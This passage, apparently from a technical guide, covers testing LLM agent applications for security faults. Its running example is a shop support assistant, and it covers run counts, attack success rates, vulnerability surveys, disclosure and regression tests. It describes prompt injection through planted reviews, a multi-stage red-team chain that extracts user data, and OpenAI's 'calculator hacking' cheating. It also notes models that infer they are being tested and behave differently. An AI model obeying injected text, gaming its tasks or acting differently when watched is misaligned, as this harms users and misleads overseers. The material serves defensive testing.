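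Execution wouldn't have removed all of the sweep's false alarms either. In 56 per cent of the 438 cases, the agent had ignored the context. For example, it reported SQL injection that let an attacker write to a database, although the server already allowed users to write to it. The attack would succeed but wouldn't let the attacker do anything new, so the tester also needs a rule about what each user may do.

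### How many runs are enough?

Even a perfect oracle can detect a fault only in a run where the fault appears. If the trigger rate is *p*, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault with a 2 per cent trigger rate and 20 runs, this is

0.98²⁰ = 0.67,

so the fault escapes about two times in three. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3,

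or 149 runs.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the trigger rate after a series of clean runs. The tester looks for the rate at which *n* clean runs in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, the answer is

p ≈ 3/n.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 300 clean runs, the 95 per cent upper bound is about 1 per cent. The approximation is slightly too high when there are few runs. After 20 clean runs, it gives 15 per cent, while the exact bound is 14 per cent.

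The shop's traffic plan had 20 sessions for each of 50 combinations of tool, role and fault. If all 20 sessions on refund authorisation pass, the fault could still appear in one session out of eight. Running 149 sessions for every combination would take 7,450 sessions, or 149,000 model calls at 20 per session. It makes more sense to add runs where a single failure is expensive, and to test the refund tool's own check with direct calls.

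When a fault appears, the tester should report the counts as well as the percentage. Three failures in 20 runs is a trigger rate of 15 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 3 to 38 per cent.

### Independent runs and unchanged settings

These calculations assume that the runs are independent, the model and settings stay the same, and the oracle catches every failure. If the oracle catches only 90 per cent, the bound rises to about 3/(0.9*n*).

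Runs often aren't independent, because testers make many messages by rewording a few templates. Kaur uses a standard correction, the design effect:

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here *m* is the number of messages per template, and ρ measures how similar the outcomes within a template are, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical). Suppose the shop sends 1,000 messages, ten wordings of each of 100 templates, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is then 1.9, so the messages give about as much information as 526 independent ones. If all of them pass, the upper bound is nearly 0.6 per cent instead of 0.3. Kaur cautions that this shortcut is approximate.

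Guided searches and planned conversations need even more care because each message depends on earlier replies. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each depending on earlier replies, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and no information shared with the first.

The settings can also change without the tester noticing. Bounite and Iklassov ran the same Llama-3.1-8B agent twice on the 400 attack cases and changed only Python's hash seed, a number that affects the order of some Python collections. The verdict changed in 59 cases because the seed changed the order in which the agent saw its tools. Across seven agents, changing the seed moved the overall success rate by at most 5 points, since changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Switching the tools from reverse to ordinary alphabetical order raised the success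 rate by up to 19 points.

Keeping the seed fixed would make the runs repeatable but would test only one tool order. If the shop releases the assistant with a different order, the results of 149 clean runs may not apply. Testers should record the tool order along with the model version, system prompt and temperature, and vary the order in some of the runs. If another company hosts the model, testers also have to check that the company hasn't changed it during the campaign.

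### What the bound doesn't cover

The 3/*n* bound applies to inputs chosen the same way as the test inputs. If 1,000 randomly generated customer conversations pass, others generated the same way probably fail less than 0.3 per cent of the time. An attacker, however, looks for a message that works, and it may be unlike anything in the test set. Kaur shows that a clean result on one set of inputs places no limit on the failure rate for another, unless the tester can justify an assumption that links the two.

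NIST, the US standards agency, reported in 2025 that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted earlier agent-hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but new attacks that testers developed for the upgraded model succeeded far more often. The model is now old, but the same could happen to any application tested only against known attacks.

An attacker can also repeat a message that usually fails. If it works 2 per cent of the time, 100 independent attempts have an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that repeated attempts raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent in tests by NIST's US AI Safety Institute.

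The same fault can have a success rate of 2 or 87 per cent, depending on the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison that gave a new attack a success rate of 89 per cent and an older one 31 per cent. The new attack had 392 tries at each request, and the older one had one. A request that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

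Differences between test sets also make attack success rates hard to compare. One published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully, which most systems could reasonably answer. A high attack success rate on that set may reflect the questions more than the model's safety. If one vendor reports that 5 per cent of attacks succeed against its assistant and another reports 12 per cent on its own test set, the shop can't conclude that the first assistant is safer.

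A tester can compare two assistants by running the same messages against both, with the same number of attempts and the same oracle. If the oracle is a judge model, the tester should also check a sample of its decisions for each assistant separately. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and a judge is 80 per cent accurate on both. Because the judge makes more false alarms on one system and misses more successes on the other, the measured success rates are 60 and 46 per cent.

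## What does such testing miss?

When a fuzzing campaign finds nothing, the application may be sound, or the tests may have missed its faults. One way to see which faults a fuzzer could miss is to start with those people have already found in real agents, by any method, and ask which tests could have exposed them.

Shen, Dai and colleagues compiled such a collection for *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* (ASE 2025). They searched GitHub and two curated lists for agent projects and kept the 50 with the most stars. They gathered reported vulnerabilities from the CVE catalogue, the projects' security advisories and their public issue lists, since developers sometimes repair a fault without publishing it. They sorted the resulting 221 vulnerabilities into 14 types and traced them to 16 root causes in seven components.

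They did not test any fuzzers, so the last column of the table is our own assessment, based on how each type of fault works.

| Type | Faults | Average severity (out of 10) | Tests that could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 48 | 9.2 | Direct calls or calls through the model |
| Path traversal | 39 | 8.2 | Direct calls or calls through the model |
| Broken authentication or authorisation | 35 | 7.5 | Direct calls under different roles |
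| Server-side request forgery | 20 | 7.4 | Direct calls or calls through the model |
| Cross-site scripting | 20 | 6.7 | Neither, without a browser |
| Denial of service | 16 | 6.5 | Mostly direct calls |
| SQL injection | 15 | 8.7 | Direct calls or calls through the model |
| Cross-site request forgery | 8 | 7.9 | Neither, without a browser |
| Command injection | 7 | 8.3 | Direct calls or calls through the model |
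| Five rarer types | 13 | 3.1 to 7.8 | Varies |

The seven types that direct calls could reach account for 180 faults, or 81 per cent. This is an upper limit, because a test also needs the right value and an oracle that recognises the result. Still, many of these faults have little to do with language models. The user interface contained 95 of them, the tools 68, and the part that displays results 29. Only 82 of the 221 depended on something an ordinary application lacks, such as a prompt or a model's output. However, the most common cause, with 52 faults, was a tool that used the model's output as an argument without checking it. AgentFuzz and VIPER-MCP were built to find faults of that kind.

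The two types marked "neither" attack a user's browser. In cross-site scripting, an attacker's script runs in someone else's browser. For example, a product review might contain a script that runs when the support assistant quotes the review to a human support agent. A fuzzer that reads the reply as text can detect the script but not whether a browser would run it. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request to the shop. A test program that drives a real browser could look for both.

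Nine faults came from loading untrusted files into an agent's document store. LangChain, for instance, had a tool that read a website's list of pages and fetched each one. If the list referred to itself, the tool would load it endlessly. A tester has to supply a hostile file, much like the planted kettle review, to find this fault, because a hostile chat message would not expose it.

The collection contains only faults that somebody found and reported, so it probably under-represents those that are hard to find. If one shop's assistant refunded the wrong customer, the fault would be unlikely to get a CVE number. The mix of fault types also depends on where researchers look. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 GitHub security advisories and also found that injection faults were the largest group. But unsafe deserialisation, in which a program rebuilds objects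 from untrusted data, was the joint second most common individual weakness, with 22 cases, while Shen and colleagues had only three.

Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) reviewed 85 papers in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*. Two-thirds concerned prompt injection, jailbreaks and similar attacks through what the model reads, while 4.7 per cent concerned tool misuse, code injection or escape from a sandbox. A team that builds its tests from published attacks may therefore end up with hundreds of hostile messages and very few tests of its tools.

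### Why a fault goes unnoticed

A directed fuzzer finds only the types of fault it targets. The types AgentFuzz targets make up 90 of the 221 faults but don't include path traversal, the second most common type. VIPER-MCP covers path traversal but not SQL injection.

A sink can also be where nobody expects one. LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to documents, had a document search that pasted the user's question into an SQL query. An attacker could use this to take over the machine through the database's own features. The shop's testers might send SQL to the order lookup but not think to send it to the document search. Automatic tools can miss such sinks too, because real projects often have undocumented points where data enters or leaves, as *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) notes.

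Other faults break a rule that nobody wrote down. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell et al., 2026) describes a customer service agent that handles card deliveries for the bank Nubank. The bank's second release added a safeguard against issuing another replacement card shortly after the last one. The first release apparently had no such safeguard. A request for a second card is well formed and comes from the right customer, so schema and authorisation tests would both pass it. Somebody has to think of duplicates before a tester can write a rule against them. The support assistant might likewise refund a clearance item that the shop never takes back, and no oracle would catch this unless it included that policy.

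People disagree about whether some tools' behavior is a fault. MetaGPT, an agent that writes software, has to run the code it writes in order to test it. If a user asks for a program that cleans up old files, testing it may involve deleting files. When someone reported that an attacker could misuse MetaGPT's ability to run code, a developer replied that "there is always a tradeoff between security and functionality". LlamaIndex's developers took a similar view of a feature that turns questions into SQL, and said people who build on it must use it safely.

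The shop's email tool is meant to send any text to any address. A fuzzer that reports every such tool will report intended features as flaws, while one that skips them all, as VIPER-MCP does with tools meant to run any command, can miss a real danger. To test the email tool usefully, someone must decide who may cause it to send an email, to whom, and with what data.

Testing misses rare faults because it runs too few sessions. If a fault appears in one of every 3,000 sessions, the shop's 1,200 test sessions have about a 33 per cent chance of including it at least once. If the shop handles 3,000 sessions a day after release, the fault will occur about once a day.

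Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) offer a partial remedy in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour and look at the highest values. These rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so a tester can extrapolate from a small test to a much larger volume of traffic. The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as in the test. But they concerned model behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry, and it is uncertain how well the method would predict application errors such as a wrong refund. The tester also has to know which behaviour to look for.

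The remaining cause is the length of tool-call sequences. *From Prompts to Pwns*, a talk about attacks on agents by Lynch and Harang (2025) of NVIDIA, ranks applications by autonomy. The simplest kind above a plain chatbot makes a fixed series of calls, so a tester can list every path in advance. At the next level, the path branches based on the input, but a tester can still trace every branch. Once the agent can loop back and call tools again, the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of calls. The support assistant's four tools allow 84 sequences of up to three calls, but more than a million sequences of exactly ten.

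Loops also let an agent correct and retry a failed attack. In an example from the talk, an agent tried to install a hostile software package, but the installation failed because the address was misspelled. The agent corrected the name and tried again. A tester who stopped at the first error would have recorded a failed attack.

### From the test environment to the live application

Testing can also miss a fault because the test environment differs from the live one. Nubank tests its agents with simulated customers and simulated tool results. Alcobaça and colleagues acknowledge that this, like any mock, doesn't test the systems behind the tools.

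The simulation was still useful for its intended purpose. Across four released versions of the card delivery agent, scores from simulated conversations correlated closely with scores from real ones, although four is a small sample. The bank also used simulation to choose a new model for the agent's successor. In a live trial, that model raised the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for human help by 8.8 percentage points. Simulated tools can therefore help a team choose between versions, but they don't show that either is secure.

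In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how far a simulated environment can distort a result. They took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying information removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They then counted various kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and compared the rates with those in real traffic after release.

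For misbehaviours whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 per cent of the time. On the types of harmful content where a comparison was possible, it was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. This is good evidence that ordinary traffic predicts ordinary failures better than such prompts do. However, for GPT-5.4, the model studied most closely, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

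The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned a form of cheating OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, Williams and colleagues used the test environment to have GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own release, then compared the result with production. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the two environments, such as tools whose results depend on outside data. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The shop could try the same check after release by replaying some live conversations in its test copy and comparing the rates.

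Models also sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently. In the same study, signs of this appeared about as often in replies to real conversations as in production, but much more often in traditional evaluations. Unrealistic test conversations could therefore make the support assistant look more careful than it is.

Settings and permissions can also cause the opposite problem, a fault that appears in the live system but not in the test. In 12 of the 221 cases that Shen and colleagues studied, developers had added a protection that works only if whoever installs the agent configures it properly. A tester who follows the setup instructions will miss the vulnerability that appears when an operator skips a step.

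Even an exact copy of production goes out of date when the application's model or tools change. The four versions of Nubank's card delivery agent ran on three different models, and the last version gained a tool that can change the customer's registered address. Tests of the third version could not have covered what an attacker might do with that tool. At OpenAI, calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues showed afterwards that their method would have revealed it before release.

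That fault was new, however, not an old one that had come back. It is hard to find documented cases of a changed model or prompt reopening a repaired security fault. Such cases may be rare, or companies may not publish them. The risk is plausible wherever a repair relies on the model's refusal, because a new model may refuse different things. If the refund tool checks ownership in its own code, a new model can't remove that check. The shop should therefore repeat its tests through the model whenever the model, system prompt or list of tools changes, and its direct tests whenever the code or permissions change.

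### Attackers who adapt

Developers usually repair an application until it passes a fixed set of attacks, so the set then contains only attacks that no longer work. NIST's tests of an upgraded Claude model support the general conclusion that attacks adapted to a target can succeed where earlier ones failed. So does other evidence from 2025 and 2026, including *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and *VIPER-MCP*.

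One example is PALChain, a part of LangChain that solves arithmetic and logic problems by running code from the model. After researchers reported that this code could run system commands, the developers blocked a list of dangerous functions. Replaying the original attack would then have suggested the problem was fixed, but researchers soon found a function that wasn't on the list. The developers added it, and researchers got around the list again using other features of Python. One developer eventually wrote that this approach could not guarantee safety, and LangChain moved PALChain into a package of experimental code.

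Shen and colleagues found the same weakness elsewhere. Of 43 attempted repairs that left a fault exploitable, 24 used an incomplete filter. After a repair, the tester should therefore rerun the old proof of concept and also start a new search against the repaired version.

### What human testers add

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 red-teaming operations at Microsoft. It argues that people have to decide which harms matter, design attacks on the whole system, and recognise harms that no existing test describes. The same team built the automation tool PyRIT and uses it heavily, so it is not arguing that automation fails.

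One of their attacks had three stages. The testers first used prompt injections in less common languages to discover the names of internal functions. They then hid instructions in content the application would read, so that it wrote a script calling those functions. Finally, they ran the script to extract private user data. A fuzzer that scored each stage separately might miss this attack, because a few function names and an ordinary-looking script don't show how the testers planned to use them.

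In another operation, the testers scanned the services of a video-processing application and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, with a known fault. A specially made video file then caused the application to return details of internal resources. No message to a language model would have exposed this, although an automatic check for outdated components might have.

The Microsoft team also argues that judge models are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, and that only people can assess how a reply might affect a user in distress. The support assistant will occasionally hear from someone who ordered something for a funeral, and a reply that follows the returns policy exactly could still be cruel.

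Lynch and Harang recommend that testers assume prompt injection will succeed and trace what could happen next. They look for any route by which untrusted text can enter a system, pass through a model and trigger a tool action. They add that most AI vulnerabilities do serious damage only when combined with an ordinary vulnerability. A person who knows both kinds can connect a planted review to an email tool with too many permissions, even if each seems tolerable alone.

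These are accounts of experience, and neither reports how many faults people found that automated tools missed. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) notes that human testing is expensive and that attacks written by large groups of paid volunteers tend to follow a few templates. A program can also try 60 combinations of tool, role and fault 20 times each overnight, which few people would have the patience to do.

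*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of automated and manual attacks. It covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 public hacking challenges, most of which involved extracting a secret from an LLM application. People solved 69.5 per cent of the challenges they tried with automation, and 47.6 per cent of those they tried only by hand. In one challenge, a chatbot had access to a film database with a hidden table. An automated session failed 613 times before the chatbot revealed the table's contents, in a reply that began by refusing the request. Few people would have continued that long, and an oracle that searched for refusals would have missed the success.

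The comparison doesn't prove that automation caused the difference. People chose their own method, and those who can write an attack program may be better hackers. More than half of the results counted as automated also included manual work. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so a higher success rate for automation is unsurprising. Manual successes took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones, but Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely automate a problem they can solve in a few minutes. The researchers work for Dreadnode, which develops automated attack tools.

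*The Attacker Moves Second* gives more reasons such comparisons are difficult. Human skill varies widely, so average results from an open contest are a poor measure of what an expert can do, and one human attempt costs far more than one automated attempt. A fairer experiment would give experts and a fuzzer the same application and the same budget, and count the distinct faults each found. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better than his attack agent at long chains of reasoning, new combinations of faults, and targets with little history of attacks.

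Until someone runs that experiment, it seems sensible to have people choose the goals and invent new attacks, and to use a fuzzer to try the variations. For the shop, a human tester might notice that the assistant treats product reviews as trusted input. The fuzzer could then test hundreds of wordings of a hostile review with each tool.

### Fuzzing and other kinds of testing

Fuzzing answers a different question from the other methods a team might use, so a clean result from one can't replace the rest.

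| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | An input that triggers a fault | That no other input does |
| Static analysis | Possible routes from input to sink, even in code that no test has run | Whether a user can make the model follow them |
| Manual penetration testing | Whether a skilled person can reach a harmful goal | How often an attack works across many variations |
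| Monitoring after release | What real users and attackers trigger | A fault that nobody has triggered yet |

Static analysis examines source code without running it. *ZeroFalse* (2025) says that such tools often treat every path through the code as possible, to avoid missing faults. In one of its examples, CodeQL, the search tool that AgentFuzz also uses, reported SQL injection although the user's text could never reach the query, because it didn't track what the program did with a list. In the shop, static analysis could quickly find the line in the order lookup that pastes text into SQL. It would be less likely to find the missing ownership check in the refund tool, because it would need a rule requiring that check.

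A fuzzer's findings are only as reliable as its oracle. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) describes fuzzing as free of false positives because it produces an input that triggers the fault. That is fair when the fault is a crash, but when ToolFuzz looked for wrong answers, almost half of its flags were mistaken.

Manual penetration testing, in which people try to break into a system as an attacker would, is good at showing the harm that flaws can cause. For example, a tester can show that a weak refund check and a guessable order number together let a customer steal money. But testers have limited time and may spend it all on one promising line of attack.

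Monitoring is the only one of these methods that observes the real application with its real users, data and permissions. It can reveal rare faults and kinds of fault that nobody expected. Williams and colleagues recommend measuring the same misbehaviours after release as before, and checking whether any important new kinds have appeared. Monitoring can miss faults too. The production data Williams and colleagues used left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so a failure that needed an attachment would not have appeared in it.

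Monitoring may detect a leak only after someone's data has been exposed. The shop could reduce that risk by keeping a few canary customers in its live database and blocking any reply or email that contains one of their addresses.

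## How do findings reach the developers who can fix them?

Blocking a reply that contains a canary customer's address stops one leak, but a developer still has to fix the fault that caused it. A developer told only that "the assistant leaked an address" would have to guess who was logged in, which tool supplied the address and whether the leak will happen again.

### What a usable finding contains

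A finding should contain everything a developer needs to reproduce the fault and check a repair. For a conventional program, the input and the software version are often enough. In an LLM application, the same message can produce a different result if the model, system prompt, tool list or role changes, so the finding has to record those as well.

Suppose one of the planned conversations in which Anna tries to get Boris's order succeeds. The finding might look like this.

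| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | A customer can read another customer's delivery address through the order lookup |
| Role | Customer, logged in as Anna through the normal login page |
| Input | Anna writes that she may have mixed up orders 4417 and 4418 and asks the assistant to compare their delivery details |
| Execution trace | Order lookup with 4417 returns Anna's record; order lookup with 4418 returns Boris's record; no other tool calls |
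| Observed effect | The reply to Anna contains "Tamberley Row", an invented street that appears only in Boris's record |
| Expected result | The lookup refuses order 4418 in Anna's session |
| Trigger rate, full reply | The street appeared in 6 of 40 runs (15 per cent) |
| Trigger rate, tool result | The lookup returned Boris's record in 22 of the same 40 runs (55 per cent) |
| Direct call | The lookup returned Boris's record under Anna's account in 5 of 5 calls |
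| Controls | Boris can see the address in his own session; two further runs ended in model errors and do not count |
| Versions | The provider's dated model name and settings, the system prompt, the code revision of each tool, the order of the tool list, and the database snapshot |
| Attachments | Saved messages, full traces, and a script that repeats the test |

With only 40 runs, the true rate for the full reply could be from about 6 to 30 per cent. The direct calls are more useful to the developer because they show that the lookup never checks who owns an order, and that the model's behaviour only affects how often a customer sees the result.

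A visible effect also makes a report harder to dismiss. *VIPER-MCP* describes a path traversal fault in which the successful message asked the agent to diagnose a loading problem. This led the agent to display the contents of the file it had read, so a maintainer could see from the reply alone that the file was outside the permitted folder.

### Shortening the input and merging duplicates

The conversation that exposed the fault probably had several messages. To find out which ones are needed to reproduce the fault, the test program removes one message, replays the rest, and leaves that message out for good if the fault still appears. This is a simple form of delta debugging, a long-established technique for reducing failing inputs.

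Shortening a failing test takes many runs when the fault is intermittent. If the fault appears in 15 per cent of runs and removing a message doesn't change that rate, 20 runs still have a 4 per cent chance (0.85²⁰) of missing it. The tester would therefore need about 20 clean runs to conclude that the message was necessary. Checking for Boris's record in the tool result takes fewer runs. The record appears in 55 per cent of runs, so four clean runs give about the same confidence (0.45⁴). The shortened version should still lead to the same tool call, or the tester may have found a different fault.

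A campaign can also produce dozens of messages that all exploit the missing ownership check. The tester can group them by the tool involved and the check that failed, but can only confirm the grouping by rerunning every message in it after someone repairs the fault. If a message still reveals Boris's address, perhaps through the document search, the leak has another cause and needs its own ticket.

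Standard labels are a poor substitute for this test. Shen and colleagues found 58 different labels from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software weaknesses, on the 221 faults they studied. Some labels overlapped, some faults had none, and one code injection fault carried the label for missing authorisation. The catalogue now has an entry, CWE-1426, for programs that use a generative model's output without validating it properly, as He and colleagues note. That label would fit both an SQL injection in the order lookup and a command injection in the email tool, even though the two need separate repairs.

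Help Net Security warns that a team can easily mistake a dashboard with 232 critical findings and automatic compliance tags for security. It advises making someone responsible for deciding which findings to fix, which to accept as known risks, and which to discard as scorer errors.

### Rating a fault that appears only sometimes

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a fault from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how an attacker reaches the fault, how complex the attack is, what account it requires, whether another user must act, and how badly it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability.

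Anna attacks over the network from an ordinary account, without help from anyone else. If the tester rates attack complexity as low and the loss of confidentiality as high, CVSS version 3.1 gives a score of 6.5, which counts as medium. CVSS has no field for the trigger rate. The closest is attack complexity, which can only be low or high. A tester could rate it high because success depends on how the model responds, which would lower the score to 5.3, or low because Anna can send the message again. With either rating, a fault that appears in half of all runs would get the same score as one that appears in one run out of a thousand.

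The base score also doesn't account for how much money a wrong refund costs or what an attacker could reach in a particular installation. *VIPER-MCP* describes a file-writing tool in bytebot, an agent that operates a computer, which pasted a file path into commands that ran with administrator rights. An attacker could gain full control, but only inside a container, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The severity depends on what data and network connections the container has. CVSS has optional environmental metrics for such differences, but the scores in public databases usually leave them out.

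CVSS scores may not help a team much in ordering repairs. The faults that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 7.9, and 74 per cent rated high or critical, so a team with a similar list would still have to decide which of those to repair first.

For an intermittent fault, the tester can estimate separately what an attacker could achieve and how often the fault would occur by accident. At a 15 per cent trigger rate, an attacker who sends Anna's message 20 times has a 96 per cent chance of seeing Boris's address at least once, and can then move on to the next order number. Limits on repeated requests would slow the attacker down, but the low trigger rate gives Boris almost no protection.

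The number of accidental disclosures depends on traffic. If one session in 500 mentions somebody else's order number, usually because of a typing error, that makes six sessions out of 3,000 a day. If the fault occurs in 15 per cent of those sessions, the assistant would reveal about one stranger's address a day without any attacker. This fault should stop the release even though its CVSS rating is medium.

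### From the report to the repair

Developers are more likely to act on findings that arrive in the system where they already track their work. SARIF, the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format, is a common JSON format for sending them there. Each result has a rule, a level, a message and usually a location in the source code. Because SARIF was designed for static analysis, it has no standard field for a conversation or a trigger rate. A team can put both in SARIF's section for extra properties and add the source line once it is known.

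*MCPLint*, an open-source tool that tests MCP servers, can export its findings as SARIF for GitHub's code scanning and in other formats for GitLab and test programs. It can also save one scan as a baseline and show which findings in a later scan are new and which have disappeared. This makes new findings easier to spot, but it can hide an accepted fault indefinitely, so each accepted finding should have an owner and a review date. *MCPLint* can use a language model to explain its findings. The model runs on the tester's own machine by default, but a team that switches to an outside provider may send that provider details of an unrepaired fault.

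The ticket should go to whoever maintains the component that can prevent the fault with certainty. For order 4418, that is the developer of the order lookup, not the person who writes the system prompt. The lookup can take Anna's identity from her session token and search only her orders. The database can enforce the same rule through its permissions, which would also protect Boris if another tool had a similar bug. A system prompt instruction not to reveal other people's orders might lower the 15 per cent, but Boris's record would still reach the model.

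A check in code can fail if it runs at the wrong time. He et al. found that gpt-engineer, an agent that edits source code, tried to confine the model's file paths to one folder by adding the folder's name to the front. It did this before resolving the parts of a path that mean "go up one level", so a path could start in that folder and end outside it.

Shen and colleagues counted the methods developers used to try to repair 159 faults, sometimes more than one per fault. Developers filtered the input in 93 cases, replaced the dangerous code in 34, added a security warning in 25, removed the feature in 13, moved it to an experimental package in 12, and isolated it in two. Filters are popular because they require little new code. Isolation has practical limits because a service with millions of users can hardly start a new container for every session, and a container doesn't help when the tool's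 purpose is to change a shared database.

Developers could also have a person approve each sensitive action, but He and colleagues point out that tired or inattentive reviewers may approve an attack. In the shop, approval makes more sense for unusually large refunds than for every order lookup.

### The regression test

After the repair, the tester reruns the original test and keeps it as a regression test to detect whether a later change brings the fault back. For order 4418, it makes sense to keep tests at three levels.

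| Test | What it checks | When to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call for 4418 under Anna's account | The tool refuses | After every code change |
| Simulated model reply that requests 4418 in Anna's session | The application attaches Anna's identity and the tool refuses | After every code change |
| Anna's original message, repeated with the real model | No record or canary reaches the model or the reply | Before a release, and after a model or prompt change |

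The first two tests need no model calls and should give the same result every time. Only the third can show whether the assistant handles the refusal well, for example by telling Anna that it can discuss only her own orders, but it costs more and its results vary between runs. The tests should check tool results and canaries, because a test that expects an exact sentence will fail whenever the model rewords its answer.

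Each level also needs a test confirming that Boris and a support agent can still look up order 4418. Without it, a developer could pass the regression test by breaking the lookup for everyone.

### Setting a release threshold

A release threshold specifies which results will stop a release, and the team should set it before testing begins. The threshold can be zero for faults that a direct call can demonstrate, such as the missing ownership check, because one confirmed case proves that the check is missing.

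The threshold for an intermittent fault should reflect how much harm the shop will accept. If the shop tolerated one disclosed address a week, at 3,000 sessions a day, the leak rate could be at most one in 21,000 sessions. By the rule of three, the testers would need about 63,000 sessions without a leak to be confident the rate was that low, more than 50 times the 1,200 they planned. The shop can't realistically run that many, so it has to prevent the leak in code.

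Rates are more useful for harms that the shop can tolerate, such as an unhelpful answer. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 per cent takes only 300 clean runs, or about 475 runs with one failure. The testers must also set the number of runs in advance. A fault that appears in 15 per cent of runs has a 4 per cent chance of passing a 20-run test. If the team allows up to five attempts and releases the assistant after the first clean test, the chance rises to 18 per cent.

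An automatic threshold also has to handle tests that did not finish. *MCPLint* returns one code when a scan has no findings and others for findings, errors, partial success and timeouts. A release program that stops only on the code for findings would let the assistant through after a timeout. The example settings in the documentation could also let faults through. They switch off one denial-of-service rule and block a release only for high or critical findings, so a medium fault like the leaked address would not stop it.

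### When a change calls for a new campaign

Rerunning the saved tests shows whether known faults have returned. A new campaign searches for unknown faults but costs more, so the shop needs to decide which changes justify one.

| Change | New search |
|---|---|
| Wording of the system prompt | A limited search, if the new text concerns tools, permissions or retrieved documents |
| Model or model settings | Yes, through the model, because attacks on the old model may not carry over |
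| A tool's code, with the same inputs and effects | Direct fuzzing of that tool |
| A new tool, or a new effect of an existing one | Yes, including sequences with the other tools |
| The description of another company's tool | The same as for the system prompt, because the model reads both |

Adding a fifth tool to the support assistant raises the number of possible sequences of up to three calls from 84 to 155. No earlier session could have covered the paths between the old tools and the new one. For example, if the new tool posts public answers to product questions, it could publish an order record that was previously visible only in a private chat.

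The shop may not know when another company changes a tool. *MCPLint* can save a fingerprint of each tool's definition and compare it later, but it returns the same success code for minor changes as for none. One added sentence could change which tool the model chooses, so the shop still needs its daily comparison of the full descriptions.

### When the fault is in someone else's software

If the testers find that the email tool's MCP server runs commands hidden in a subject line, they need its maintainers to fix it. Coordinated disclosure means reporting the fault privately, giving the maintainers time to prepare an update, and publishing the details afterwards. The two sides usually agree on a publication date, often about 90 days after the report, so that an unresponsive maintainer can't keep users uninformed forever. A CVE number then helps other operators check whether they run an affected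 version. The shop doesn't need a CVE number for a fault in its own order lookup, because nobody else has to install the fix.

Liu and colleagues contacted developers through GitHub issues and email as soon as they had confirmed each AgentFuzz finding by hand. Some developers were still working on repairs when the team submitted the paper, so its detailed examples hide the applications' names. A table does list the number of faults in each named application, but this reveals much less than a working attack would. Anyone can read an ordinary GitHub issue in a public repository, so a reporter should send the proof of concept through a private channel.

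When Dreadnode tested Llama Scout, it published the model's replies word for word, including code for running malicious programs and steps for chemical synthesis. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that he had not coordinated with Meta beforehand and that the work was mainly for awareness and demonstration. He also hadn't checked whether later versions of the model resisted the same attacks. Advance notice would have achieved less here than for an MCP server, because Meta can't update copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. But it could have given Meta time to examine newer versions, and the researchers could have reported their success rates without printing the harmful replies.

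Prompt injection reports can also fall outside a vendor's rules. Bug bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting faults, often treat security faults and unwanted model behaviour differently. According to Shen and colleagues, a LlamaIndex developer wrote that SQL vulnerabilities generally qualify for neither a bounty nor a CVE number under the project's policy. The shop should read the provider's current rules before it reports, and describe the effect as well as the injection. "A customer received another customer's address" is easier to assess than "the model ignored its instructions".

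### Who owns a shared fault?

If a planted kettle review makes the assistant email Anna's orders to a stranger, three parties could each have prevented it.

| Party | Its part in the fault | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model obeyed an instruction in a review | Train the model to resist such instructions |
| Author of the email server | The tool sends any text to any address, as designed | Add a setting that limits recipients |
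| Shop | One session combined untrusted reviews, private orders and unrestricted email | Allow email only to the address on the customer's account |

The shop should take responsibility for this finding because it chose the combination and can restrict the recipients before release without waiting for anyone else. It can still report the other two weaknesses, since another application may use the same model or server less carefully.

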